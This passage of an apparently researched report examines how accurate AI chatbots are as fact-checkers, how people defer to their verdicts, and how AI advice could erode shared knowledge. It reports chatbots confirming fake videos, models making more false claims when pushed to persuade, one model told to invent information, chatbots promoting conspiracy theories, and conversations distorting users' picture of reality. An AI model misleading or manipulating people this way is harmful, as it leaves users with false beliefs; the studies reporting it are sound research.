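Political controversy alone doesn't seem to make the systems disagree. Grok agreed with its rivals about the shooting of Renee Good, and Truth Social's engine contradicted Trump about his own election. The clearest splits have appeared where somebody influenced the outcome, as with censorship in Russia and China or the sources used in Grokipedia's most controversial articles. There are only a few such cases, and researchers have looked hardest where they expected to find them.

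If two AI systems disagree about whether the Bucha massacre was staged, the cause may be a government that restricts what one of them can answer. If a user settled the question by majority vote among systems, the result would partly reflect such restrictions.

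## How often AI verdicts on disputed claims are right

Deferring to an AI system makes sense only if its verdicts are right more often than your own. To measure its accuracy on disputed claims, researchers need a separate source of answers, and they usually use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The studies' results vary widely, partly because an old political claim is much easier to check than a video from this morning, and partly because fact-checkers disagree with each other.

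### Grok and Perplexity against human fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, is the largest study of AI verdicts in everyday use. Its February 2026 version covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

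Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern, so these ratings alone aren't evidence that the bots have a political slant.

The two bots' verdicts agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 6.8% of all verdicts on posts that both bots rated were wrong. The real share is probably higher, because the bots can also both be wrong about the same post.

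For 100 posts, the researchers compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers:

| | Agreement with a human fact-checker |
|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X | 57.7% |
| Another human fact-checker | 64.0% |

Versions of Grok tested through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach the model, agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly from the 64% between humans. xAI therefore seems to have had a better fact-checker than the one answering on X. The public bot may do worse because it replies quickly and draws on other users' posts, but this is a guess.

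In a later version of the study, from September 2026, Wack and Warren report that three professional fact-checkers rated a larger sample of 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On these figures, Grok was almost as close to a human fact-checker as another human was, partly because the humans agreed with each other less often than in the earlier sample.

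The February version also includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of their beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A verdict's effect can therefore depend on the system's name as well as on whether it is right.

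### What agreement with experts measures

The 54.5% figure measures how often Grok agreed with fact-checkers, which can differ from how often it was right. Even a system that was always right would disagree with fact-checkers whenever they were wrong.

Suppose that every claim is simply true or false, and that each fact-checker is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 64% of the time, *p* must be about 76%. A perfect system would then agree with a fact-checker only 76% of the time. Grok, which agreed 54.5% of the time, would be right on about 59% of claims, and Perplexity on about 65%. On the September figures, the fact-checkers would be right 72% of the time and Grok 68%.

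The 64% figure isn't a strict ceiling, but it limits what we can conclude from the comparison. The calculation also assumes that fact-checkers make errors independently. If they share mistakes, their agreement overstates their accuracy.

Some claims have no single correct rating. If a politician quotes a genuine crime figure from an unusually bad year, one fact-checker may rate the claim true and another misleading, even though they agree on every number. For such claims, an AI's "accuracy" means its agreement with whichever standard the researchers chose.

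In-between ratings probably account for much of the measured disagreement. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts by judging only whether each post's central claim was accurate. Among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with about 82% of Grok's "true" and "false" verdicts, compared with 52.6% agreement in the larger study, though the samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. When Grok had given a mixed verdict, Perplexity rated 100 of 167 claims accurate, all of which a stricter count would treat as disagreements.

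Community Notes provide another standard. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites a finding from the first version of the Grok and Perplexity study that the bots rated true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes called misleading. These percentages aren't necessarily error rates, because the bot and the note could both be right about some posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts that Grok had judged true disputed only the framing, the context or a side detail, not the central claim. The notes also aren't purely human, since AI systems wrote roughly 18% of those rated helpful in early January 2026, according to the news site Indicator.

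### Breaking news and images

AI systems have made some of their clearest mistakes on new images and videos for which no one had yet published a reliable account. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor whom Glauser interviewed, points out that language models have no stored information about current events. A search tool can help only after accurate information is available online.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, that drew more than 6.8 million views on X in June 2025. Users tagged Grok about the video 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Some replies contradicted each other within the same minute. Others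 cited a caption reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Grok started citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance, and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic. Its answers improved, though a few still called the footage real. The improvement came from the work of people who had already checked the video, so it is weak evidence of Grok's own ability to spot a fake.

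Accurate news can also mislead a model. When users asked about a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok drew on genuine reports of the fighting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, and replied that the footage appeared real. The reports made such a scene plausible but weren't evidence that the video was real. Grok was more careful with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and consistently declined to confirm it in more than 170 replies.

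DFRLab collected nearly 130,000 Grok posts about the war, but the 31% figure comes from a single video and isn't an error rate for all the posts.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested more claims and more systems. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing their own article. In five months they found 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its results don't give an error rate. It also groups errors by claim, so a single entry can include several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real.

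Full Fact lists 33 errors from before publication, 27 of which involved a picture or a video. As well as accepting fakes, the models sometimes rejected real footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, mistook genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates for AI-generated video.

Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its articles. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right. Other errors persisted. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made a new error by claiming that he wasn't the mayor.

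OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the API, not the products most people use, and Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But it did so after Full Fact had published its articles, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day. In the earlier study, Grok's API versions did better than the public bot, so using the API doesn't always make a model look worse.

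OpenAI's other objection, that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, is stronger. A model that can't open the picture has to guess from the surrounding text. Someone who pastes a link into a chatbot may get a similar guess, but the result doesn't measure how well the model can judge an image it can see.

A much larger test, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, looked at answers to news questions in general. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing, so it isn't the share that were false.

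### Known falsehoods and settled science

Chatbots do better on false stories that somebody has already documented. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted. The stories had all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI summary rejected the premise.

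On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. NPR also found that chatbots left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while AI search summaries did so more often. That is a concern because more Americans read search summaries than use any chatbot.

An earlier audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. With only ten claims, one unusually convincing story can noticeably change the result. Scores can also change sharply from year to year. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later.

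The leading AI systems give similar answers on settled science. PsyPost describes a comparison in which Grok, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all gave evidence-based arguments for mainstream positions. They expressed less confidence about how life arose from non-living matter, which scientists haven't settled. This is encouraging, although agreeing with the mainstream is accurate only where the mainstream is right. Martel thinks AI can be very helpful with well-debunked conspiracy theories and often-repeated myths.

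### Old political claims and ready-made answers

A model might fail because it reasons badly or because it lacks the right information. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes. The study gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024, and asked them to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

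They scored the answers with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, it combines how often the model was right when it used that rating with how many of the claims that deserved the rating it found. It then averages the six results, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers then compared several ways of improving on this:

| What changed | Effect on the score |
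|---|---|
| A model trained to reason at length | about +0.06 on average |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | +0.35 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | +0.50 |
| Summaries of PolitiFact articles, standard models | +0.26 to +0.66 |

The Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited sources. The PolitiFact summaries helped most, and brought GPT-4o to 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

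The experiment mostly tested whether the model could find the relevant summary and copy its rating. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and when the researchers supplied six summaries, the one for the claim in question was among them 98% of the time. Web search could provide the same shortcut, because GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. To test whether models can weigh evidence, the researchers would have had to leave the verdicts out.

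The low scores without search also need careful interpretation, because choosing the right rating out of six is hard. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it chose only between true and false. On the full six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to 47% for "Mostly True" ones. Someone who asks whether a claim is basically true may therefore get a better answer than the six-point scores suggest.

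Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that almost 99% of the sources the search models cited had a generally credible rating from NewsGuard, but the mix leaned left. The researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search tools or the range of credible sources available.

### How the choice of claims affects the score

Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims they expect to be false. In a dataset of 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Among the posts that X users asked Grok about, Grok rated 51.4% true when it gave a clear verdict. A program that always answered "not true" would match 92% of the fact-checkers' verdicts, but it would be right on only about 49% of those Grok posts, if Grok's verdicts are correct.

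A program that called every claim false would get a perfect score on NPR's and NewsGuard's questions, which all concerned false claims. Tests like these measure how often a chatbot accepts a false claim, but not how often it rejects a true one. Both errors matter to X users who ask about posts they doubt, since about half of those posts may be accurate. Community Notes can't be used to measure how often chatbots reject true posts, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

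Full Fact's claims were false or misleading and circulating widely enough to need an article, so they were probably harder than the average question. DFRLab's airport video was unusual for the same reason. The Grok and Perplexity study comes closest to everyday use because it starts from what people asked, but its comparison with fact-checkers covers at most 188 posts. It also includes only requests in English, while *Asking Grok* found that most prompts to Grok were in other languages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) assembled 61,514 claims in several languages because existing tests often neglect linguistic diversity.

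### The models behind the numbers

The studies also tested different generations of models, some of them now well out of date:

| Study | Systems tested |
|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?* | Grok and Perplexity on X, February to September 2025 |
| DFRLab | Grok on X, June 2025 |
| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
| NewsGuard | 11 chatbots in January 2026, including ChatGPT-5.2 |
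| Full Fact | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, from February 2026 |
| NPR | Popular chatbots and search tools, summer 2026 |

None of these results covers a model released since August 2026. The finding that reasoning adds little is especially dated, because DeVerna and colleagues tested early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, without web search. It is therefore weak evidence about newer systems that plan their own searches and compare what they find.

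The results of NewsGuard's January audit and NPR's summer test can't be compared to measure progress, because the tests used different questions and counted failures differently. The chatbots repeated falsehoods a little over 28% of the time in the first and failed to debunk about a quarter of the falsehoods in the second. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same fresh claims on the same day, including some true ones, before any fact-checker had published an answer.

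## Whether people stop judging for themselves

A wrong verdict does less harm if the person reading it notices the mistake. Critics of AI arbiters fear that people will gradually stop noticing, and often call this the erosion of independent judgement. The phrase covers at least four effects, each of which would look different in data:

- Changed belief. People believe something different after reading an AI system's answer. This alone is no sign of lost judgement, because good evidence also changes beliefs.
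- Less checking. People open fewer sources, or accept an answer that they could easily have tested.
- Lost skill. After relying on a system for a long time, people do worse than they used to when they have to work without it.
- Misplaced confidence. People become surer of their answers without being right correspondingly more often.

Researchers need to see how people respond to a system's wrong answers in order to tell lost judgement from sensible trust. People who have stopped judging for themselves will accept wrong answers as often as right ones, while those who still judge will accept them less often. Researchers cannot detect this difference in an experiment where the AI is always right.

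### When the assistant is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026) directly tested whether people stop judging for themselves in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

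In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. A third had no help, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the right answer | 71.0% |
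| Assistant gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much judgement people gave up, because many would have reached the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, which means that a wrong assistant reduced them by almost a third. That is a large drop for puzzles like the bat and ball, where anyone can check the answer with one addition.

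In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the assistant's wrong answers 72.3% of the time and its right ones 67.4%, so they showed no sign of telling right from wrong, though the difference from participants without a time limit wasn't statistically significant. In the third, paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered them.

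Still, trusting the assistant may have been reasonable. Nobody had warned the participants that it would be wrong about half the time, and an unaltered chatbot would probably do much better. On the first experiment's figures, access to the assistant raises average scores as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people relied on it just as much, they would answer about 67% of the puzzles correctly, up from 46%. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In the experiment, the same reliance on the assistant led people to accept its wrong answers and benefit from its right ones.

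It also gives the clearest evidence of misplaced confidence. Average confidence was 65.3% without the assistant and 77.0% with it, and people who received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. The assistant was wrong about half the time, so people who had it got only about 51% of the puzzles right. If confidence is read as the share of answers people expected to get right, those with the assistant were overconfident by about 26 points and those working alone by about 20, so most of the overconfidence was present without the AI.

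### Wrong verdicts on real news

A participant can solve a puzzle by thinking, but usually can't tell whether a news story is true that way. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT or by humans.

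ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. Readers' belief in the true headlines labelled false fell by about 13 percentage points. Their belief in the false headlines labelled unsure rose by about 9 points, perhaps because some readers took "unsure" as a hint that the story might be true.

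This is deference to wrong answers, but on a much smaller scale than surrender. A 13-point fall means that, on balance, about one reader in eight changed their answer. That result is based on only four headlines, and the 9-point rise on two.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks improved this ability by 18 points. Human fact-checks helped more mainly because they made people more willing to believe true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed true headlines only three times. The comparison therefore shows how little a poor fact-checker helps, but people can learn from an AI, as they did in the survey experiment on Grok and Perplexity.

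### Arguing with a chatbot

In 2024, Costello and colleagues reported in Science that people who believed a conspiracy theory believed it less after discussing it with a chatbot, and that the effect was still present two months later. Independent judgement should lead people to give up a false belief when they hear good counter-evidence, so the study is not evidence that such judgement is eroding. However, Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments showed that chatbots can also promote conspiracy theories.

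*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 19 models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Models told to present facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

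The extra facts were less reliable, though:

| | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

People responded to the number of claims a model made, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. The mistakes themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

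*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

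Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or two to three a minute. Few people could check claims at that rate, and the participants weren't good at sensing which were false. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The finding seems to cover human persuaders as well as AI, so it is a weakness in how people judge fast arguments rather than a habit they picked up from using chatbots.

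These results may not fully apply to factual verdicts. The topics were political positions, which depend partly on values, and the systems were instructed to persuade. Someone who asks Grok "is this true?" usually gets a short reply from a system without that instruction. Length and interaction matter, since in the 2025 experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

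### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one of them in 2025 and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. They followed up the debating experiments after five to ten months, by which time the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

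That is reassuring about a single conversation, but it may not apply to somebody who asks a chatbot about the news every day, because each answer might renew the effect before it fades.

Lost skill is the hardest effect to detect in short experiments. Researchers would have to let people use a system for months, take it away and then compare them with people who never had it. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues reporting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it. Fact-checking is only loosely comparable, because endoscopists constantly practise one visual skill, whereas most people have never learned to trace the origin of a photograph. They may have less skill to lose, but they could still lose the habit of looking for a second source.

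### What users check

In October 2025 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Most took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened them (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, *Action, Ease & Personalization*, 2026). One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

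They did check when the stakes were high. People looking into their legal rights, for example, went on to government or law firm websites. They also checked when an answer clashed with what they already thought. Checking surprising answers is sensible, but if you check only those, you miss any mistake that fits what you already believe. The most common way to check was to ask a second chatbot, which may well make the same mistakes as the first.

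The interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are neutral. Some worried that they were biased, while others thought them less biased than the news media. Many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". But nobody in either country relied on chatbots alone to follow events, and well over half remembered getting inaccurate information from one, though they kept using them. The study describes people's habits, but 53 interviews are too few to show how common those habits are.

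Larger surveys show more wariness. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which covers many countries, 20% of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news in general. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Using chatbots might build trust, or people who already trust them might be more likely to use them. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in August 2025 that 75% of adults never got news from chatbots and fewer than 1% preferred to get it that way. Among those who did get news from chatbots, about half said they at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

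These surveys may miss the most relevant behaviour, because a person who asks Grok about a video, or reads an AI summary above search results, may not think of it as getting news. The Decoder also reports that, in the Reuters Institute's survey, only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. This is evidence of a decline in checking only if people used to check more, and few newspaper readers ever contacted a reporter's sources.

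### Distorted beliefs in ordinary conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for more serious harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One harm it looked for was "reality distortion", where, roughly, a conversation leads the user to a false picture of the world. It found a severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that it had happened in 0.048%, or about one in 2,000.

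Small rates can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 affected conversations, and the second about 48,000. The rates could also be much higher among conversations about disputed facts, because people use chatbots for many other things. If one conversation in twenty concerned a disputed fact, and all the distortion happened in those, the second rate would be almost 1% among them.

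The true rate could be even higher, because a user who accepts a false answer without replying leaves no sign of it in the conversation. The researchers warn that finding no distortion doesn't mean none occurred. The study covers one company's chatbot, and that company did the analysis.

### Control over your own beliefs

Philosophers use the term "epistemic agency" for people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that AI can weaken this control without taking away people's freedom to believe what they like. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this.

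Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI, especially on social media, could make it harder for someone to change their mind about a belief, such as a belief about race. Propagandists can use AI to target them. Personalised feeds can surround them with people who share the belief. AI systems can also make statistics so readily available that they look no further. If they see a correlation between skin colour and success, they may take it as support for the belief and never ask what causes it. They can still reject the belief, but keeping it takes less effort.

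A chatbot could also make it easier for Claire to change her mind, because she could ask it what causes the correlation without admitting her doubts to her family. Several of the people Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed valued being able to ask questions without fear of judgement. AI could strengthen or weaken her control, depending on whether she asks and what it answers.

The usual reply to worries like Coeckelbergh's is that people have always relied on others for most of what they know. Coeckelbergh himself accepts that knowledge is social. Hila treats such reliance as normal, provided that people understand why a claim is true or, failing that, keep assessing whether their source is reliable. Hila considers this a duty in the fields where they are competent. By that standard, someone who trusts a chatbot on photographs because she has often compared its answers with reliable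 reports is still judging for herself, while someone who trusts it because its answers come with a link is not.

Hila's deeper worry is that accurate systems remove the incentive to understand anything, which would leave more people with what Mill called dead dogma. More accurate systems would make this worse. None of the experiments here measured whether people understood the facts they accepted.

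The reply from history shows that relying on a chatbot isn't in itself a loss of judgement, but it offers less reassurance that people assess their sources. Few of the interviewees knew much about how chatbots produce answers, and almost none could explain how journalists work or how they themselves decided that a news outlet was credible. People may never have had some of the independent judgement that critics fear they will lose to AI.

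## Effects on the human institutions that check facts and produce knowledge

People who never check facts still benefit from those who do, and so do AI systems. Grok's replies about the fake airport video improved once it had a Community Note to cite, and GPT-4o did far better on old political claims when given PolitiFact's work. If people check less because an AI system has given them an answer, there will be fewer checked facts for everyone else to use, including future AI systems.

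In the aggregator model, an AI system distorts the weight given to what people already know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a more extreme possible outcome, in which people stop finding things out.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody, while context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, is about one person's situation. A doctor who records every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't treat it, so the economists assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

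The same effort can produce both knowledge that solves a person's own problem and knowledge that helps others. For example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug to get her own system working. She may also learn something that would help many other people if she wrote it up on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, but she gains little from doing so. Shared knowledge therefore grows mostly as a by-product of people solving their own problems.

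Suppose an AI system advises each person on her own situation. An engineer with a bug to fix then has less reason to hunt for it herself, so she produces less of the general knowledge that comes as a by-product of the search. Her choice is reasonable, since she gets a good fix for less work, but later engineers inherit less of that knowledge.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge, *X*, as a precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's errors. A larger *X* means smaller errors. From one generation to the next it changes like this:

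*X*(next) = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (*X* + *C*)]

*C* is what everyone's effort adds to the stock of knowledge each generation, and Σ² is how much the world changes in that time. Suppose Σ² is 0.25 and the stock is 2. Contributions of 2 per generation exactly maintain it. If contributions halve permanently, the stock settles at about 1.56. If they stop, it falls to 1.33, then 1, then 0.8, because what people know becomes increasingly out of date, even though nobody has forgotten anything.

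Contributions would then fall below half, because people gain less from effort when there is little general knowledge to combine it with. As the stock of general knowledge shrinks, people make less effort, which shrinks the stock further.

### When shared knowledge collapses

Whether this feedback ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return on it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return on a little extra effort makes people cut their effort by about a third.

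If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If it is above 4, a community can end up in either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. The outcome depends on how much general knowledge the community starts with, and more accurate AI raises the minimum it needs to avoid collapse. Beyond a certain accuracy, the better state disappears and every community ends up with no general knowledge.

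The table shows the model's long-run results with an elasticity of 5. The other inputs are illustrative, so the percentages are not estimates of when a real collapse would occur.

| Right about own situation, using AI but no effort | Right about own situation, with effort | Right about general knowledge | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 59% | 92% | 55% |
| 61% | 64% | 88% | 56% |
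| 68% | 69% | 72% | 50% |
| 71% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The first improvement in AI helps slightly and saves people effort. After the next, people make fewer good decisions than they did without AI. After a further improvement of three percentage points, general knowledge eventually vanishes, and the AI's advice becomes useless even though it is more accurate than ever about each person's situation.

### Making AI advice less precise

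In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI does harm only by discouraging effort, so they consider having a regulator add random noise to its advice, which they call garbling. If general knowledge has already run low, the regulator would first block the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow AI advice up to the precision that makes people best off in the long run.

A regulator capping precision would have little room for error. In very large communities, the ratio of the best precision to the precision that causes collapse approaches a number that depends only on the elasticity. That ratio is above 0.8 whenever collapse is possible, so a cap set 25% above the best precision would exceed the collapse threshold. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to set such a cap.

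Deliberately garbling an AI system's answers also looks worse for disputed facts than for investment advice. A system that could tell whether a flood warning was genuine would sometimes have to give a vaguer or less reliable answer so that people kept checking facts for themselves. The person asking would be less well informed, mostly for the benefit of other people later.

In the model, a less drastic remedy is to get better at pooling what people learn. This always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely, but the returns diminish quickly. Once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the AI precision that a community can tolerate by roughly the same amount.

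### Objections to the model

Posts on social media claimed that the model proved AI would destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reply in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the model describes only what happens under certain conditions. The most important is a high elasticity of effort, which the economists didn't estimate. Professional standards, curiosity or an employer's rules could keep people working even when AI makes the work less rewarding.

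This is right about sudden collapse, but with an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Each generation in the model chooses its effort once and then disappears, so there are no older people whose main work is passing on what they know. Robbins draws on research in evolutionary anthropology that explains long human lives partly by the help that grandmothers give to younger relatives. A retired engineer who writes guides for beginners isn't trying to fix her own bug, so AI advice about bugs doesn't remove her reason for writing.

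In one extension of their model, the economists add a steady inflow of general knowledge that doesn't depend on ordinary people's effort. They have in mind "synthetic data" from AI systems that can check their own work, as in games or formal proofs, but Robbins points out that grandmothers would have the same effect in the equations. With any such inflow, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it still falls as AI gets more accurate, and a community can still get stuck at a low level. The inflow from older experts may not be steady, because today's experts learned by doing the beginners' work that AI now makes less necessary.

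To address part of the objection that AI can improve general knowledge as well as give personal advice, the economists also consider a version of the model in which better AI pools people's discoveries more effectively. General knowledge still declines as AI becomes very accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. The economists also allow people to direct their effort towards one kind of knowledge or the other. If halving their effort reduced their public contribution by only 29%, for example, collapse would require an elasticity above 8 instead of 4.

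People might spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi consider this a possible refutation, but none of these extensions covers it. A reporter who no longer has to debunk old rumours could investigate new ones. If people generally did this, AI could increase the stock of shared knowledge.

The model also fits disputed facts imperfectly. The question of whether Newsom's photographs were genuine has the same answer for everyone, so a verdict on them is closer to general knowledge than to personal advice, and in the model general knowledge encourages effort. But public knowledge can still be a by-product of private effort, as it is in the model. Someone who traces a photograph to satisfy her own curiosity may post what she finds, and she won't do either if Grok has satisfied her curiosity first. Last year's fact-checks are little help with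 this morning's video, so a fall in checking would do damage sooner than in medicine.

### Questions nobody posts any more

Stack Overflow offers the clearest evidence that people contribute less in public once they can ask an AI system in private. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The comparison removes the effect of a general slump in programming, which would have reduced questions there too, but not the effect of a problem that affected only Stack Overflow at the same time.

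Public questions can fall without a fall in knowledge, because programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or on their companies' internal pages, where researchers can't count them. The effect on other people is much the same, since they can't read those answers. But the distinction matters for the model, in which people stop learning as well as sharing.

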